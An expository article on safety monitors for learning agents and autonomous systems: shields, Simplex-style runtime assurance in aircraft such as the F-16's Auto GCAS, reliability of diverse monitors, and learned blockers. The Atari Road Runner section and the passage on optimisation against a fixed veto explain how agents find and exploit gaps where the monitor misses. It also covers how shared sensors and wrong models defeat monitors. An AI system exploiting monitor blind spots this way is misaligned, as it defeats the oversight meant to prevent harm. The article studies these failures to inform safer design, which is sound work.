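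Könighofer and colleagues then asked whether an agent trained under a shield learns to be safe by itself. They trained neural networks for 270,000 steps with rewards that encouraged the risky tactic of cutting off the opponent. One network trained without a shield and one with an ordinary shield. Two others received a penalty of 100 points for every action the shield blocked, the same as for losing a game. Each network then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one that blocked actions with a risk above 0.01.

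| Training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Ordinary shield, threshold 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with penalties, threshold 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with penalties, threshold 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the four networks did about equally well and never lost through a collision. With it off, the network trained under an ordinary shield had 302 games that it did not win, compared with 130 for the network trained without one. Penalties for blocked actions closed less than half of the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suspect this is because penalizing an action that might lead to a crash some moves later teaches the network less than the crash itself.

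In terms of the identity from the first section, training under a shield can make the agent propose harmful actions more often. That does no damage while the shield catches all of them, but a shield that misses a given fraction will let more through. The Snake results come from one game and a handful of training runs, so the size of the effect could be different elsewhere. The direction is plausible, though, since an agent that never crashes has little chance to learn what leads to crashes.

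*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) describes the same reliance when researchers switch a shield off suddenly. It proposes applying the shield with a probability that falls over time, so that the agent experiences some of the consequences of its mistakes. This is an option only where those mistakes are tolerable, for example because the shield was stricter than necessary.

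### The MiniGrid experiments

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that connects shield computation to common tools for training agents. Pranger and Könighofer demonstrate it in MiniGrid, a widely used collection of grid worlds, which they extended with slippery tiles and moving adversaries.

In the first test, an agent had to cross slippery ground beside a lava field, where it slipped north or south with probability 0.1, depending on the slope. The test compared shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 against training without a shield, averaging five runs of each. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent eventually earned reasonable rewards, but it kept falling in throughout training.

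The threshold in effect sets a minimum distance from the lava. In a simplified version where the agent slips one tile towards the lava with probability 0.1 per step, a step on a tile next to the lava has a risk of 0.1. With one tile in between, reaching the lava takes two slips in a row, so the risk is about 0.01, and with two tiles it is about 0.001. Each tenfold reduction in the threshold therefore adds about one tile of detour. The 2025 review found a similar effect in a drone simulation with gusts of wind. A shield with a threshold of zero made the drone fly all the way around a building. The drone earned more reward with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, which allowed it to fly between the buildings.

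In the second test, an adversary moved through the grid. Pranger and Könighofer computed a shield against its worst possible behaviour, with a threshold of zero. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal while avoiding the adversary, whereas the unshielded agent never learned an effective way to avoid it.

These experiments show that a shield works when its model is right. They could not test a wrong model, because the software generates the model from the environment's own definition, so the two always match. For a real robot, somebody has to write the model or estimate it from data.

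### Changing one flow limit

Suppose a repair raises the pressure in the water tank's supply pipe, so that up to 3 litres per second can now flow in, and nobody updates the shield. It still allows the valve to open when the tank holds 93 litres. In the worst case, the level rises to 96 litres after one second and 99 after two, and the tank overflows during the third. The correct limit would now be 90 litres, because three seconds can add 9 litres.

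The shield still blocks every opening from 94 litres upwards and wrongly permits openings at 91, 92 and 93. On a test set with one harmful opening at each level from 91 to 99, it would miss three out of nine. But an agent that learned from penalties never to open the valve above 93 litres makes harmful openings only at the three levels the shield gets wrong, so the shield's conditional miss rate for that agent's openings is 100%.

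The jump from 93 to 96 litres is evidence of the error, since the abstraction allows at most 95. By the definitions of Alshiekh and colleagues, this observation takes the game to the paradise state, in which the system has already won. This is because the shield has to work only in environments that conform to the abstraction, and this one does not. Every action in the paradise state counts as safe, so a shield built exactly to the definitions would now permit anything. The agent could hold the valve open until the tank overflowed, or keep it closed until the tank ran dry, and the shield would neither intervene nor raise an alarm.

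This is easy to improve. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that reaching such a state in the field proves the abstraction wrong, so an engineer could use it to trigger an alarm and a fallback that doesn't depend on the model, as in some aircraft. That would help only if the error shows up in the shield's observations, and many errors don't.

Suppose instead that the flow limits are right but the level sensor reads 5 litres too low. At a true level of 98 litres, the sensor reads 93, and the shield permits the valve to open. A second later the tank is overflowing. The sensor now reads 95 and stays there, because the level can't rise further. The abstraction allows a constant reading while the valve is open, so no later reading will contradict the shield's incorrect label, "between 1 and 99 litres".

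Hidden states cause similar trouble. When part of the situation is unobservable, a shield can track every state consistent with the observations so far and permit only actions that are safe in all of them. If the valve can jam open but the model has no state for a jammed valve, the tracked states never include that possibility. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) warns that a shielded agent may violate the requirement if the model's graph of possible transitions differs from the true one.

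A wrong model can also make a shield too strict. If no more than 1 litre per second ever flowed in, opening the valve would be safe up to 96 litres, and every refusal at 94, 95 or 96 would be a false alarm. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how a shield may block useful behaviour, or stop the agent from ever completing its task, when the environment breaks the shield's assumptions.

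### When the agent shares the error

Whether the outdated flow limit leads to an overflow depends on what the agent has learned. If the agent trained on the real tank after the repair, and overflows reduced its reward, it may have learned not to open the valve at 91 litres or above, even though the shield wrongly permits it.

However, if the agent trained in a simulator that the engineers wrote from the same data sheet, opening the valve at 93 litres never caused an overflow during training. If a full tank also saves energy, the agent may routinely open the valve at that level. The same outdated number then leads the agent to propose a harmful action and the shield to allow it. A faulty level sensor has the same effect if the agent and the shield both use its readings.

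The Snake experiments suggest that the shield and the agent can also fail together without sharing a mistake about the environment. Suppose the shield was correct during training and the agent relied on it to avoid collisions. If conditions then change and the shield starts to miss collisions, the agent is poorly prepared to avoid them itself.

An agent and its shield can also learn from the same experience. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the model's transition probabilities while the agent explores and recompute the shield as the estimates improve. Neither the agent nor the shield has much data about states the agent has seldom visited. The effect depends on how the shield handles uncertainty. Suppose the data show only that an action's risk lies between 10% and 30%, and the limit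 is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper bound and blocks the action, whereas an optimistic one uses the lower bound and allows it. With a robust shield, the shared lack of data leads to false alarms instead of misses, but in extreme cases the shield blocks so much that the agent can't collect the data needed to make it less strict.

### The limits that the 2025 review names

In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, five researchers who helped develop the method, including Könighofer, Bloem and Pranger, list its dependence on the model among their key insights. They add that a shield can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. A robot that works from camera images therefore depends on its vision system for much of its safety, and the shield may well use the same vision system as the agent.

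Model size also limits shields. Current methods can handle models with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. When the agent can observe only part of its environment, computing an exact shield is hard or even impossible in general, so engineers have to settle for shields that block some safe actions. A strict shield can also slow learning by keeping the agent from useful experience.

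The paper's open questions include how to obtain a reliable model and how to maintain guarantees in a changing world. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues partially answer the first. They use sampled transitions to compute, for each state and action, a set of probability distributions that contains the true one with high confidence, and their shield guards against the worst case in every set. In their experiments, this kept agents safe in environments whose probabilities were unknown. Agents whose shields relied on single best estimates sometimes violated the safety requirement, which is direct evidence that ordinary estimation errors can make a shield fail.

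The guarantee still applies only to the environment that supplied the samples. Brorholt and colleagues openly state that they assume the environment doesn't change and that the engineers already know which transitions are possible, so that only the probabilities are uncertain. The repaired water tank breaks both assumptions. The higher pressure can take the tank from 93 to 96 litres in one second, a transition that the old model doesn't contain. The shield would not allow for it, however cautious the estimates of the known transitions' probabilities were.

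## A simple monitor with a trusted fallback: runtime assurance in aircraft

The water tank's shield required a model of everything the environment might do and a search over all the system's possible responses. Aircraft engineers often use a simpler method. They choose one emergency manoeuvre as a fallback and work out from which states it still succeeds. An unverified controller flies until the aircraft is about to leave those states, and then a monitor switches control to the verified fallback. Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and colleagues developed this design, called the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s.

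Aerospace engineers call the wider family of such designs "run time assurance". Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, stress that the safety argument does not refer to how the main controller works, so engineers need not repeat it when that controller changes. This would solve the problem from the first section, where a monitor's conditional miss rate rose after the agent was retrained. But the argument holds only if the monitor has accurate information about the aircraft's state and the real aircraft behaves like its model.

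### When to switch

A monitor has to intervene while the fallback can still keep the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. The monitor therefore needs to check whether the system is still in the recoverable set R. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines R as a set of safe states such that, if the fallback takes over in any of them, the system stays in R from then on.

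Suppose the monitor checks the controller every η seconds. The state x is in R, and the controller proposes the action u. Passing u commits the system to it until the next check, and by then the system may have hit something or ended up where the fallback can't help. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) therefore requires a switch whenever

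Reach≤η(x, u) ∩ U ≠ ∅ or Reach=η(x, u) ⊄ R.

U is the set of unsafe states. Reach≤η contains every state the system could pass through before the next check, and Reach=η contains every state it could be in at the next check. Safety follows by induction. If the monitor passes u, the system stays safe during the period and is in R at the end of it. If the monitor blocks u, the system is still in R, where the fallback works.

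This assumes that the fallback acts at once. If it takes δ seconds to have any effect, R must shrink to the states from which the system can still recover after that delay. Take a jet in a 45-degree dive at 200 metres per second, which loses about 140 metres of altitude every second. Pulling up at 5g, five times the force of gravity, brings it out of the dive along an arc that costs about 300 metres. If the jet first needs one second to roll its wings level, it must start the manoeuvre at 440 metres or higher. And if the monitor checks only twice a second, it has to switch below about 510 metres, because the next check would come 70 metres further down. In general,

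switching altitude = L + w(δ + η),

where L is the altitude lost in the pull-up and w is the rate of descent. The formula assumes that the dive doesn't steepen in the meantime. A common way to allow for that is to shrink the recoverable set by the fastest possible change of state multiplied by the length of a time step.

In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) says that confusing safe states with recoverable ones is a common error. In the example, a monitor that waited until 300 metres would start the pull-up at 160 metres, and the jet would hit the ground. Al-Eryani also requires the fallback to have more control authority than the controller it replaces, since otherwise it can't undo what that controller did.

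The recoverable set R depends on the fallback because it contains only the states from which the fallback's particular manoeuvre is safe. A shield's winning region contains every state from which some sequence of actions is safe. A crude fallback is easy to verify, but the monitor has to intervene earlier. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that combine several fallback controllers so that the monitor need not intervene as early.

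Monitors that look for signs of failure without considering a fallback have no such timing built in. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robot policies and compared their alarms with the last checkpoint at which an intervention could still have saved the attempt. In more than half of the episodes where both times could be determined, every monitor raised its alarm too late. The paper cautions that the chance of recovery often disappeared early, so a late alarm doesn't by itself prove that the monitor was slow.

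### The F-16's ground collision system

The US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on its F-16 fighters in late 2014. The system guards against controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

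The F-16's collision-avoidance system compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital terrain database, and takes account of what the aircraft can do (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). If it predicts an imminent collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override it.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at almost 9g. His jet fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while his instructor radioed three times for him to recover. Around the third call, Auto GCAS took over and pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In two other cases, which the Air Force Safety Center described to Popular Science, the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground.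 This variation is consistent with a switching condition that depends on speed and dive angle.

The official count of aircraft and pilots saved has grown slowly. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, at one point credited it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, the latest in July 2020. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch repeated the company's figures in December 2026 when she announced that Israel's F-16s would also get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

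These saves are strong evidence that the veto works in real emergencies, but they aren't enough to calculate its conditional miss rate. That also requires the number of crashes it failed to prevent. AFRL claims that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind, which would mean a miss rate of 2%, but the number of saves alone can't confirm that figure.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. This makes sense for a fighter that often flies low on purpose, since pilots are likely to disable a system that keeps interrupting them. This priority also explains why the system waits until the last moment to act. The test squadron at Edwards Air Force Base reported adjusting the trajectory predictions, recovery manoeuvres and altitude buffers after 2010, both to protect pilots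 in more situations and to reduce nuisance activations. Neither AFRL nor Lockheed Martin publishes a nuisance rate beside its count of saves, so it is hard to judge how many nuisance activations accompanied those saves.

Auto GCAS has an unusual advantage in that it and the human pilot tend to fail for different reasons. A pilot who blacks out or becomes spatially disoriented does not corrupt the terrain database or navigation data that the monitor uses. A learned pilot that flew by the same data would share more of the monitor's possible errors.

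Learned controllers already fly fighter jets. In July 2026, *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reported the first flight of an F-16 that the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had modified so that an AI agent can control it. In an earlier programme, an AI agent flew a dogfight in another modified jet, the X-62A. In the F-16, a human pilot supervises the agent and can take back control by flipping a switch. This resembles Simplex in outline, with the pilot as both monitor and fallback. But nobody can compute a pilot's recoverable set as one can for a fixed roll and pull, and the δ in the switching formula now includes the time the pilot needs to notice the problem. Hobbs and colleagues recommend automatic run time assurance for such tests because it lets engineers try an unverified controller on real hardware.

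### A monitor that may be perfect

Even a correct switching condition has to be implemented in software, which may contain faults. The Knight–Leveson experiment ruled out simply multiplying the failure rates of the controller and monitor. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a different pair of numbers that can be multiplied.

Their starting point was the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults, so it was required to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The other is hard-wired and so much simpler that it might have no design faults.

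Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby call B "perfect" if it would never fail in a safety-critical way, however long it operated. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that B is not perfect. The argument takes three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the two together never fail. A joint failure therefore requires that A fail and that B be imperfect.
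2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does.
3. B either has a fault or doesn't, and this is the same for every demand. Learning that B is imperfect therefore says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand, so that probability is still p_A.

It follows that

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

There is no covariance term, because the second step already assumes the greatest possible overlap between the failures.

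For a veto, p_B is an upper limit on the conditional miss rate, and retraining the agent does not change it. But p_B is an average over all the monitors that the same development process might have produced. If p_B is 1%, 99 out of 100 such monitors never miss, but an operator could have the remaining one, which may miss every harmful action the agent proposes.

### Evidence for perfection

Littlewood and Rushby list evidence that could justify a small p_B: a formal specification that demonstrably captures the safety requirement, a machine-checked proof that the software meets it, and tests without failures. Engineers can also generate the monitor automatically from the specification. The proof matters most because it covers difficult inputs as well as easy ones. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but admit that nobody has experience in assessing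 such probabilities. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the operating record of similar earlier systems as further support.

The standard is strict, because a single failure in final testing invalidates the claim and the monitor has to be replaced. A neural network that predicts harm is known to be imperfect once it has misjudged one dangerous case in its test set. Its p_B is then 1, and the inequality gives only p_A, the failure probability without any monitor. Such a monitor may still be very useful, but we can't show that with this inequality. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, relax the standard to "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that it makes no practical difference, but few learned monitors would meet that standard either.

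Dependence also returns in the assessors' beliefs. Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and an assessor who sees A fail in a test may start to wonder whether the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both systems. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for causes that would defeat both:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates in the absence of such causes. With C at 1 in 100,000, P_A at 1 in 1,000 and P_B at 1 in 100, the limit is about 2 in 100,000, half of which comes from C. If both P_A and P_B improve to 1 in 10,000, their product falls to 1 in 100 million, but the limit stays at about 1 in 100,000.

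Two incidents they discuss show what C has to cover. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their supply tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could raise an alarm, but the warning computer ignored its alarms unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of those computers still counted as healthy even though it could no longer send commands to the pumps.

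In 1997, an Airbus A300 went into a series of stalls and rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. A monitor on the aircraft treated roll rates that high as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but its designers had judged plausibility by normal flight, so it raised a false alarm in the conditions where one could do the most damage.

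### When different states look the same

For a monitor that watches a continuously running controller, Littlewood and Rushby replace C with M₁, the rate of failures caused by components the two share, such as sensors. The limit becomes M₁ + F_A × P_B, where F_A is the controller's own failure rate and P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. Suppose the controller fails once in 100,000 hours, the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and a shared sensor causes an undetected failure once in 10 million hours. The sensor then accounts for about 90% of the total, so even a perfect monitor would lower the total by only about 10%.

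The loss of a Taiwanese F-16V in January 2026 suggests how this could affect Auto GCAS. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that the pilot had radioed about a fault in the mission computer, which kept him from seeing his flight path or determining his altitude. The jet did not have Auto GCAS. A former F-16 instructor argued in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that Auto GCAS could not have acted if that computer had failed, because it uses the computer's data. This is one expert's view, not an investigation's finding, but it describes a single fault that would disable both the pilot's instruments and the veto.

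A plausible but wrong signal, like the one from the water tank's sensor that read 5 litres too low, is worse than a missing signal, because a missing signal can be noticed. If a recoverable state and an unrecoverable one produce identical measurements, any switch that depends on those measurements must treat them alike, so it either interrupts a safe flight or lets a dangerous one continue.

Al-Eryani proves when this can happen for linear systems, in which the next state and the measurements are weighted sums of the current state and the inputs. Such a system is observable if its measurements over time determine its state. Suppose up to q measurement channels may be wrong by any amount, nobody knows which, and the monitor does not intervene as long as the state is well inside the recoverable set. The monitor can then guarantee safety, whatever the controller does, if and only if the system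 remains observable after any 2q channels are removed. The theorem assumes that the other channels have no noise, that switching is immediate, and that the controller can drive the system into the states that the measurements fail to reveal.

For altimeters, the condition amounts to a majority vote. If one altimeter may be wrong, at least one must remain after any two are removed, so the aircraft needs three. If it has only two and they read 1,000 and 300 metres, the aircraft could be at either height, and more computing power would not show which.

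The monitor can work without the whole state if the remaining channels determine the quantities on which safety depends. In Al-Eryani's simulated mobile phone network with six cells, the monitor could tolerate one unreliable channel when safety meant that no cell was overloaded, and three when safety depended only on the total load. Channels known to be trustworthy help even more, because once they determine the state by themselves, all the others can be wrong. The limits of one and three apply to one small network, and Al-Eryani warns that tiny errors in a model fitted to data can change the number of unreliable channels the monitor can tolerate by a factor of three.

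If the condition fails, a cautious monitor can still preserve safety by switching to the fallback whenever any state consistent with the measurements would require it. With the two altimeters, it would act as if the altitude were 300 metres. Without measurement noise, it never misses a necessary switch, but one faulty altimeter can trigger the fallback at any height. If the controller and the monitor share a single altimeter that may be wrong, every altitude is consistent with its reading, so the only safe policy is never to let the controller fly.

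Random errors are easier to deal with because they have a rate. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) limits the probability, at each step, that the monitor's list of permitted actions includes one from which the system can't recover. It also includes a probability η that the safety analysis of the fallback is wrong. Both must hold for every controller under consideration. The total risk over a mission is then at most η plus the sum of the limits for all steps. With a limit of one in a million per step, 10,000 steps add at most 1%. If errors are also independent from one reading to the next, repeated measurements reduce the risk further. An altimeter that is wrong on a random 1% of readings will be wrong three times in a row only once in a million, but repeated readings don't help if the altimeter is stuck at 1,000 metres.

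A limit based on an error rate can't simply be carried over to a stuck sensor. If the calibration data contain no such fault, the distribution-shift term in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* can approach 1, and a monitor that misses every time would then still meet the limit. The same ambiguity can arise with working sensors if a learned encoder maps two different scenes to the same latent, as can happen in visual navigation.

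## A veto learned from human interventions: the Atari blocker

Engineers can compute a shield or a recoverable set only if they can write down what counts as harm and how the environment responds. Often they can't, although a person watching the agent would know when to step in. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had people watch the agent and intervene for a few hours, then trained a neural network to imitate their decisions and take over as the monitor.

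"Trial without Error" aims for an agent that learns a task without causing a single catastrophe. Ordinary trial and error can't achieve this, because an agent without prior knowledge learns to avoid a harmful action only by trying it or something similar. The paper tests a veto learned from human interventions on three Atari video games.

### From the human to the blocker

A person watched a slowed-down game and saw each action before it took effect. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty instead of the usual reward. The system stored every screen and proposed action, with a label for whether the person blocked it. After about 4.5 hours, the researchers trained an image-processing network, the "Blocker", to predict the labels. The Blocker then replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game at normal speed.

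The blocker's training data therefore came from the agent's own early behaviour. Both networks also worked from the same screen, but the agents in Pong and Road Runner received it as a small grey image, and the blocker received a larger one in colour.

The blocker scores each proposed action between 0 and 1, and the system blocks those above a threshold. Saunders and colleagues wanted no misses and accepted false alarms to achieve this. Their method starts with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raises it until the agent can learn the game. This makes the veto about as strict as the task allows. But when setting the threshold, they could check for misses only in the labelled data, which contain nothing the agent had not yet tried.

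Losing an Atari game harms nobody, so the researchers had to declare certain outcomes catastrophic. They chose ones that a player can still avoid at the last moment, which means the overseer needs no skill at the game and a crude fallback is enough.

| Game | Catastrophe | What happens after a block | Catastrophes under the final blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The agent's paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | The paddle moves up | None |
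| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The agent's action goes ahead without the shot | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | The agent chooses again | About 1 per 10,000 frames |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The agents in Pong and Space Invaders also learned to play well under the blocker, so it was not blocking every action.

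The blocker succeeded in Space Invaders after the researchers fixed a gap in its training data that the human's vetoes had caused. When the overseer stopped the agent from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it, where it could avoid penalties. It therefore rarely went under the other two barriers, and the researchers estimated that collecting enough examples there would take 70 hours. They solved this by starting some games with the agent in the centre or on the right.

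Saunders and colleagues also tried penalties without blocking. In Pong, the penalty exceeded any reward the agent could earn in a game, yet the agent never stopped entering the forbidden zone entirely. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that keeps learning loses what it learned about situations it no longer encounters. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action kept fluctuating between one in a billion and 0.3. The agent stopped attempting catastrophic actions only when the researchers froze the network and made it always take its most probable action. The blocker therefore has to stay on as long as the agent keeps learning.

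### The Road Runner failure

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird chased by a coyote. The main way to lose a life is to touch the coyote, which is easy to avoid on Level 1. But agents often discover that they can raise their score by dying there at the right moment. The bird then repeats part of Level 1, where an agent scores more than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

An early version of the blocker kept deaths very rare at first. After 16 million frames, the death rate climbed almost to the level seen without oversight. Videos showed that the blocker still prevented the usual trick, but the agent had found another version, moving along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues presume that the blocker missed these deaths because this position looks different from others. Agents had also found ways past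 an even earlier blocker.

The researchers then looked through the 20,000 frames of training data, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell from one in 500 frames to one in 10,000. Without oversight, it was one in 200.

The researchers report correcting labels, not adding examples of the corner. If unfamiliarity had been the whole problem, better labels on the same frames should not have produced such a large improvement, so part of the blind spot probably came from human mistakes that the network had copied. The results also don't show that the repair was permanent. The new blocker still failed to prevent some deaths, and an agent that trained for longer might have learned to exploit one of its gaps.

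### Optimisation against a fixed veto

The Road Runner blocker influenced the agent by determining which deaths earned a reward, whereas the judge that Guan and colleagues tested had no influence on the robot arm's training.

Suppose a certain way of dying earns the agent R points if it succeeds and costs c points if the blocker stops it. If the blocker misses it with probability m, an attempt earns on average

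mR − (1 − m)c,

which is positive only if m is greater than c/(R + c). When R and c are equal, the agent profits only from deaths that the blocker misses more than half the time. Reinforcement learning makes profitable behaviour more frequent and unprofitable behaviour rarer, so the agent's remaining harmful proposals concentrate where the blocker is weakest. The agent doesn't need to know that there is a blocker. Saunders and colleagues describe the process as a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network gets wrong.

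The following table uses invented numbers. The blocker misses 1% of ordinary deaths and 90% of deaths in the corner, and it doesn't change during training. The counts are per 100,000 frames.

| Stage of training | Ordinary deaths proposed | Corner deaths proposed | Deaths that get through | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1,000 | 1 | 11 | 1% |
| Middle | 200 | 20 | 20 | 9% |
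| Late | 100 | 400 | 361 | 72% |

By the end, the agent proposes half as many harmful actions as at the start, but about 33 times as many get past the blocker. A test set from the early stage would still give a miss rate of about 1%.

The penalty c would have to be more than nine times R to make the corner unprofitable. If the blocker missed every corner death, no penalty for blocked actions would deter the agent there, because the agent would never receive it.

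This mechanism requires that harmful actions earn reward and that the agent keeps learning while the veto is active. A policy that is no longer being trained doesn't search for gaps in the blocker, but retraining it with the same blocker restarts the search.

In ordinary Pong, entering the forbidden zone earns nothing, so the agent had little reason to look for gaps in the blocker. For a harder test, Saunders and colleagues trained one agent on a modified Pong that rewarded entering the zone, then ran it with the blocker in place. They did the same with agents that used other network designs and another learning algorithm. The blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered the game.

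This is good evidence that a learned veto can cope with agents that did not supply its training data, including one that often proposes harmful actions. It is weaker evidence that the veto would withstand an agent optimised against it, because the catastrophe-seeking agent learned its behaviour before the blocker was added, when its rewards did not depend on getting past one. The forbidden zone is also very easy to recognise, since only the position of one paddle matters, so the blocker may have had no gaps to find.

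### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a human must spend as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. The product is about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

The ratio was this low because the untrained agent kept trying to move the paddle into the zone at the bottom of the screen. After about 200,000 frames, it had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the overseer had started with such an agent, labelling would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or 111 days without a break.

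Harmful examples take much less human time to collect from a clumsy agent than from a competent one. But the conditional miss rate depends on the mistakes that remain once the agent is competent, and an overseer who stops after a few hours hardly sees any of those. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all of them. Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching that many frames would take a year or more.

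They suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, and bringing the human back when the agent's behaviour changes or the agent nears an unfamiliar region. The second idea needs a detector of unfamiliar situations. That detector must not miss any new catastrophe either, so the idea partly moves the problem to another monitor.

### Safety critics

Later methods did without human labels where a system can detect failures by itself, for example when a robot falls over. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a "safety critic", a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure later on. It learns from the relation

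Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)].

I(s) is 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise. The expectation E is over the possible next states s′ and the actions a′ the agent would take there. The discount factor γ gives distant failures less weight, so if the agent is certain to fail in k steps, Q is γ to the power k. With γ = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.2, the critic would block an action that leads to certain failure in seven steps, where Q is 0.21, but allow one that leads to certain failure in eight, where Q is 0.17. Whether seven steps is enough depends on how long the fallback needs to prevent the failure.

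Srinivasan and colleagues first trained the agent and the critic together where failures were tolerable, then trained the agent on a harder task while the critic could veto its actions. In simulation, a four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4, and about three times as often without the critic.

They also prove that the agent's risk stays below the threshold if the critic is accurate and its training data cover every state and action the agent later encounters. They state that their experiments don't rely on these assumptions, and they leave unfamiliar inputs to future work. The critic learns from the agent it will oversee, so neither has been trained on situations the agent never entered.

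The second phase also optimises the policy against the veto, in a sense, because training rewards the policy for choosing actions that the critic rates as low-risk, while the published procedure leaves the critic unchanged. The policy can lower its risk rating by acting more safely or by moving towards actions whose risk the critic underestimates. The falls that Srinivasan and colleagues report don't show how often the policy exploited such underestimates.

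In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) gave the critic data that didn't come from the agent's own attempts at the task. Before training, they deliberately steered the system towards obstacles and recorded the collisions. This keeps the ratio ρ low, and in a simulated task of lifting one block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results. The critic then kept learning from the agent's experience, so it can close a gap the agent finds, but only after the gap has led to accidents. In the block task, leaving out the recorded accidents hurt results much more than switching off the later updates, which suggests that the deliberately collected data mattered more.

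When the critic's estimate exceeds the threshold, a second learned policy, the recovery policy, takes over and tries to reduce the risk. Across six simulated tasks, this method's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the critic had predicted the violation, so the system could have called a human instead.

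That is only reassuring if the human would still have had time to act. An alarm that comes after the last recoverable state is a miss by the standard Terrosi and colleagues applied to their braking monitor. The recovery policy also learned to minimise the critic's estimate, so one error in the critic could both delay the alarm and misdirect the fallback. In the block tasks, a fallback that planned with a learned model of the dynamics worked much better than one trained on the critic's estimates alone. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning made up for some of the critic's errors.

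### Shields learned from mistakes

The simplest learned shield is a list of past mistakes. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) store every catastrophic state-action pair in a table and block it from then on. The shield misses each mistake only once, and it raises no false alarms if the entries are correct. In a grid world with hidden lava, ten agents sharing one table learned the best policy about ten times faster than ten with separate tables.

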